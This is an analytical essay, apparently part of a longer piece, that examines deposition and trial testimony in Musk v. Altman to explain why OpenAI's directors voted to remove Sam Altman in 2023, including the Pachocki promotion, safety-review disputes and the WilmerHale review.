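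These ties gave Sutskever a reason to protect OpenAI, which could easily have meant going easy on Altman, who led it. Instead, he stood by his charge that Altman had lied, in a case that threatened both Altman's job and OpenAI's finances. His testimony about Altman's honesty therefore went against his financial interest, which makes it more believable. His stake has little bearing on his testimony about Pachocki's promotion, since the value of his shares does not depend on whether he acted out of pride or principle in 2023.

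The answer "at least a year" suits Sutskever. He now runs a competing AI company, and it is better for his reputation if he is remembered as a scientist who acted on a long-held concern than as one who turned on his chief executive over a colleague's promotion. But he also made unflattering admissions, including that he waited for Altman's friends to leave the board and passed on accusations he had not checked. He confirmed the Journal's report that he had been waiting for the right board, but denied its claim that he had expected employees to cheer the firing. He said he had thought they would not feel strongly either way.

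Sutskever was already describing the Pachocki episode as a lie in his memo in the autumn of 2023, before Musk sued and before newspapers had written about Sutskever's pride, so he did not invent the explanation for the court. That does not make it neutral, because he wrote the memo to persuade three directors to dismiss Altman, and an accusation of dishonesty was far more likely to do that than a complaint about his own rank.

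## Why did the other three directors vote to remove Altman?

Removing Altman took four of the board's six votes, and Sutskever had only one. On 16 November 2023, the day before the announcement, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner all signed the document that ended Altman's employment, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). The other three had no obvious stake in whether Sutskever or Pachocki ranked higher, so their votes need a separate explanation.

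The directors' announcement gave no examples of Altman being less than candid. Neither did their statement two days later, which said that his "behavior and lack of transparency in his interactions with the board" had kept them from supervising the company. Toner finally gave some examples in May 2024, on the podcast The TED AI Show. She and McCauley gave more in depositions that the jury watched in *Musk v. Altman*. Most of what the public knows about D'Angelo's reasons comes from Toner and McCauley.

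Toner testified that there was "no one single cause", only a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, as Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). McCauley described "buckets of concerns", which The Mendocino Voice (2026) listed as resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from OpenAI's senior leaders. Sutskever's complaint about Pachocki would belong with those from senior leaders, but much of what was in the other two categories had nothing to do with Pachocki.

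### What the directors already knew

Toner said in a podcast interview that the board "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" when it launched in November 2022 (Hetzner, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, 2024). Shivon Zilis, then also a board member, testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about the lack of notice. Zilis is not a neutral witness, since Musk is the father of her children. But she left the board months before the vote and sent Altman a warm message after he was fired.

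Altman's defence is that ChatGPT was a low-key research preview. It ran on a model that had been available for about eight months, and he had discussed a broader release plan with the board. A sceptical blog post, *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, concludes that his silence about the launch would be serious only if he had broken a rule the directors had set, and no such rule is public. That seems right if the launch is judged alone. Toner, however, testified that the episode made her think Altman was "not motivated" to help the directors supervise the company, as quoted in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026).

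In April 2023, Altman emailed the board to suggest that D'Angelo step down because of a conflict of interest. D'Angelo's company, Quora, sold a product called Poe that used language models from OpenAI and its competitors. This surprised Toner, according to deposition excerpts in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), because the board had already agreed that a conflict was unacceptable only if a director was closely involved with a company training its own advanced models, which Quora was not doing. Brockman then gave a different reason, saying that D'Angelo was causing communication problems by being both a customer and a director. Toner persuaded Altman to discuss this with D'Angelo first, but later learned that Altman had never tried to resolve it. She came to think that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" to remove a director who had become more active.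 That is her interpretation of their motives, and it was reasonable to worry about a director who also bought from OpenAI's rivals. Still, the episode gave her grounds for distrust about six months before Pachocki's promotion.

D'Angelo also prompted the discovery that Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. At a dinner, some founders and investors asked him how the fund was structured, and he emailed the board to find out. The first worry was fairness to OpenAI's investors, since OpenAI was giving engineering help to start-ups whose profits might go to other people. When the directors learned who owned the fund, they also objected that Altman had not told them, although he sat on the board as a supposedly independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Altman testified that he held the position temporarily, for tax reasons, and never received any money from the fund, according to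 Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Even if that is true, it does not explain why he had not told the directors.

Toner described two other disputes about the board's independence. Altman wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to Will Hurd's political campaign while expecting Hurd to return as a director. He dropped the idea when Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo objected. The directors also could not agree on whom to add to the board. They considered four AI safety researchers (Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra), while Altman mostly proposed people from commercial start-ups. Toner agreed with the lawyer questioning her that Altman had stalled. On a board this small, one new member could decide whether Altman stayed, so both sides had reasons to hold out besides a candidate's expertise.

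### Safety reviews and Murati's evidence

Musk's lawyer asked McCauley about six incidents, and she agreed that each had added to the board's concerns. They included the ChatGPT launch, the failure to appoint a safety expert, and three incidents involving safety reviews. Altman had told the directors that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, a claim they came to regard as untrue. He had not told them about a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without a safety review. He had also claimed that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from a safety review.

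Murati gave a first-hand account of what appears to be the GPT-4 Turbo incident, which Sutskever knew about only through her. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the DSB. She checked with Jason Kwon, the company's senior lawyer, whose account did not match Altman's. Asked under oath whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered, "No." To be safe, she made sure the model went through the review.

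Murati's account supports the charge of dishonesty better than the claim that Altman released something dangerous. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked an expert witness to assume that GPT-4 Turbo had been released without a safety review. If Murati was talking about the same model, that assumption was wrong. The mismatch between what Altman and Kwon said could also have begun as a misunderstanding, although Murati did not describe it as one.

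Murati's complaints about Altman went well beyond this model. She testified that she worried about his "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). This closely resembles Sutskever's complaint that Altman told him and Pachocki "conflicting things". Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026) reports that she also said yes when asked whether Altman had undermined her and whether he had set executives against one another. Murati now runs a competitor to OpenAI, so she has an interest in how people see Altman. But she had put similar criticisms in writing on 30 September 2022, more than a year before the promotion. She told him then that "constant panic" about projects, people and goals was creating "chaos and churn", and asked him to bring concerns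 about her work to her rather than to other people.

Toner testified that what Murati and Sutskever told the directors materially advanced the directors' own concerns. In the 2024 interview, she said most of these conversations took place in October 2023. She said that two executives had described "psychological abuse", sent screenshots, and said that Altman was not the right person to lead OpenAI to AGI. She did not name them, but the description fits Murati and Sutskever. Murati's lawyer had earlier denied that Murati had approached the board to get Altman fired or had supported its decision. Murati said that individual directors had asked her for feedback and that she told them only things Altman had already heard.

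Whatever Murati had wanted before the vote, she soon worked to reverse it. Between Sunday evening and Monday morning, she and Altman exchanged 78 text messages about whether he could return. She told him she hoped Nadella could help "undo" the board's choice of Shear, and her signature came first on the staff letter demanding Altman's reinstatement. Toner complained that Murati never told her team how much her evidence had influenced the directors. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see who would prevail, without realizing that her own choice would decide it.

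Murati testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process people could trust. She also stood by her criticisms, calling them "completely management related". These positions are compatible, because someone can think a chief executive is dishonest and still prefer keeping him to letting the company collapse. Her switch to Altman's side damaged the board's case with employees, but it is weak evidence that what she had told the directors was false.

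### The quarrel over Toner's paper

The sixth incident on McCauley's list began in October 2023, when Toner co-published a paper that presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. Altman had a legitimate grievance, and told her that she had harmed OpenAI by criticising it in public.

The directors objected to how Altman then represented one director's view of another. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026), he told Sutskever that another director had suggested Toner should resign, which that director denied. The director, McCauley, confirmed in her deposition that Altman had misrepresented her as saying that Toner should "obviously" leave. Altman has said that he "respectfully, but very significantly" disagrees with Toner's recollection of events.

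McCauley's opinion mattered because removing Toner would also have taken four votes. Sutskever admitted that he supported her removal at one point, and his vote would have made three with Altman's and Brockman's. McCauley or D'Angelo could have supplied the fourth, so if Altman did invent McCauley's support, he invented the vote he needed. The published pages of Sutskever's deposition do not show whether he supported Toner's removal because of what Altman had told him about McCauley.

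McCauley knew what she had said, but she depended on other directors to tell her what Altman had attributed to her. If Altman made the claim only to Sutskever, the evidence for this incident depends partly on Sutskever's word. The New York Times reported that Altman had called several directors, and the New Yorker reported that they compared their accounts afterwards, but nobody has published those accounts.

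Toner said the quarrel happened in late October, when the directors were "already talking pretty seriously" about firing Altman, so it cannot have started that discussion. But it does make it harder to see her as a disinterested judge. Altman had by then tried to push out two of the three independent directors within about six months, and both voted to remove him. They could reasonably have seen those attempts as attacks on the board's oversight, and they also had a personal interest in keeping their seats.

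### What the testimony leaves out about Pachocki

Sutskever's brief answer about "conflicting things" is the only known sworn statement about the Pachocki episode. The published excerpts of Toner's and McCauley's depositions do not mention the episode, nor do the available reports of Altman's and Brockman's testimony.

This is weaker evidence than it might seem, because much of the independent directors' testimony came in reply to Musk's lawyers, who wanted to show that OpenAI had escaped its nonprofit's control and neglected safety. A disagreement about who should direct research would not have helped them much. The six incidents in McCauley's testimony came from the lawyer's list, and she was not asked to rank them or add her own.

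Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo knew about the episode because the Altman memo had a section on it. They were also hearing from Murati that Altman habitually told people opposite things. They already had other reasons to believe Altman behaved this way, and they probably saw Pachocki's promotion as a further example.

### The staff letter about Q*

Reuters reported on 22 November 2023 that several OpenAI researchers had sent the board a letter before the firing, warning of a powerful discovery that became linked to Q*. Its two anonymous sources described the letter as one of several grievances behind the firing, but Reuters had not seen it. The Verge reported the same day that, according to a person familiar with the matter, the board had never received such a letter and research progress had played no part in the firing.

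Anonymous sources contradicted each other at the time, but later evidence favours The Verge's. Toner, speaking on the record, disputed that a technological advance had frightened the directors. None of McCauley's six incidents involves Q*, although Musk's lawyer would have had good reason to ask about a letter in which OpenAI researchers warned of danger. Someone may have written such a letter, but there is no good evidence that it influenced the directors.

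### Were the directors too easily persuaded?

Kevin Scott gave another explanation for the three votes in his email of 19 November. He thought the independent directors were inexperienced and therefore open to a pitch from an aggrieved colleague. If he was right, Sutskever's resentment could explain the whole decision, because the others would have been acting on his grievance without knowing it.

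Toner testified that Sutskever's approach to her was a starting point for the decision. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. The directors did not hear Altman's or Brockman's side before voting, look at either man's personnel file, or consult Microsoft and other investors. Sutskever's memo suggested people they might want to talk to, including the OpenAI employees Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he did not know whether anyone had done so and did not recall discussing it with the other directors.

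At least one accusation in the memo seems to have been wrong, or badly overstated. Sutskever had written, based on what Murati told him, that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Toner repeated in 2024 that the firm had fired him. Its co-founder Paul Graham denied this, saying Y Combinator had told Altman to choose between running it and running OpenAI, and would have been happy for him to stay. Graham is an old ally of Altman's, but unlike the directors, he was there at the time.

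Toner said the directors kept their plans secret because Altman would have done everything in his power to stop them if he had found out. Given what happened the following week, that fear was realistic. It explains why they did not confront him early and perhaps why they were afraid to question his staff, but not why they still gave no examples of his alleged lack of candor once he was gone. Altman testified that, when they fired him, they would not say how he had failed to be candid.

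But Scott's theory leaves out what the directors knew without Sutskever's help. They knew how they had learned about ChatGPT, and that Altman had tried to remove D'Angelo, proposed giving money to Hurd and resisted their candidates for the board. D'Angelo's questions had revealed who owned the startup fund. McCauley connected only one of her six incidents, the claim about GPT-4 Turbo, to screenshots, though the one about Toner's paper may also have reached her through Sutskever. She knew firsthand about the ChatGPT launch and the deadlock over new directors. Her published answers do not show how the board learned about the GPT-4 enhancements or the test in India.

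The directors had tolerated some of these problems for up to a year. Toner said that Altman had an innocent-sounding explanation for every incident, and for part of that time they did not have the votes to remove him. Sutskever and Murati then gave them evidence from inside the company that his behaviour towards the board was typical of him, which probably turned their distrust into a willingness to remove him. Sutskever's case persuaded them because it matched what they had seen, which is also why they should have checked it more carefully.

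### The WilmerHale review

The law firm WilmerHale examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that a "breakdown in trust" between the directors and Altman led to the firing, and that the board's original announcement accurately described its reasons. This strongly supports the view that the directors meant what they said, since the summary came from a company that had just taken Altman back.

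The firm also found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development did not cause the decision. This can be consistent with McCauley's testimony about safety reviews, because she complained that the directors could not believe what Altman told them about the reviews, not that a particular model was unsafe. Bret Taylor, the new chair, said that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024).

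The summary criticizes the directors for acting on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. WilmerHale concluded that they had the authority to dismiss him but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". That conclusion leaves open whether they were right to distrust him and whether he had lied.

OpenAI announced that its board had "full confidence" in Altman and Brockman, and Taylor said "we" had reached that conclusion unanimously. If he was speaking for the whole board, "we" included D'Angelo, who had signed Altman's dismissal less than four months earlier. D'Angelo may have changed his mind about Altman's honesty, or he may have decided that OpenAI was better off with Altman after nearly all its staff had threatened to leave.

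OpenAI has never published a full report of the review, so outsiders have only a summary issued by a company that had decided to keep Altman. Toner and McCauley complained about this in The Economist, and Zilis testified that she was worried that the public had not learned what really happened. McCauley also doubted that Taylor, who oversaw the review with Larry Summers, could be impartial about Altman, who had previously proposed him as a director. Sutskever, whom the firm interviewed, said he knew of no reason to question Taylor's or Summers's independence. The summary does not mention Pachocki or any dispute between executives, so it does not show how much weight the directors gave each complaint.
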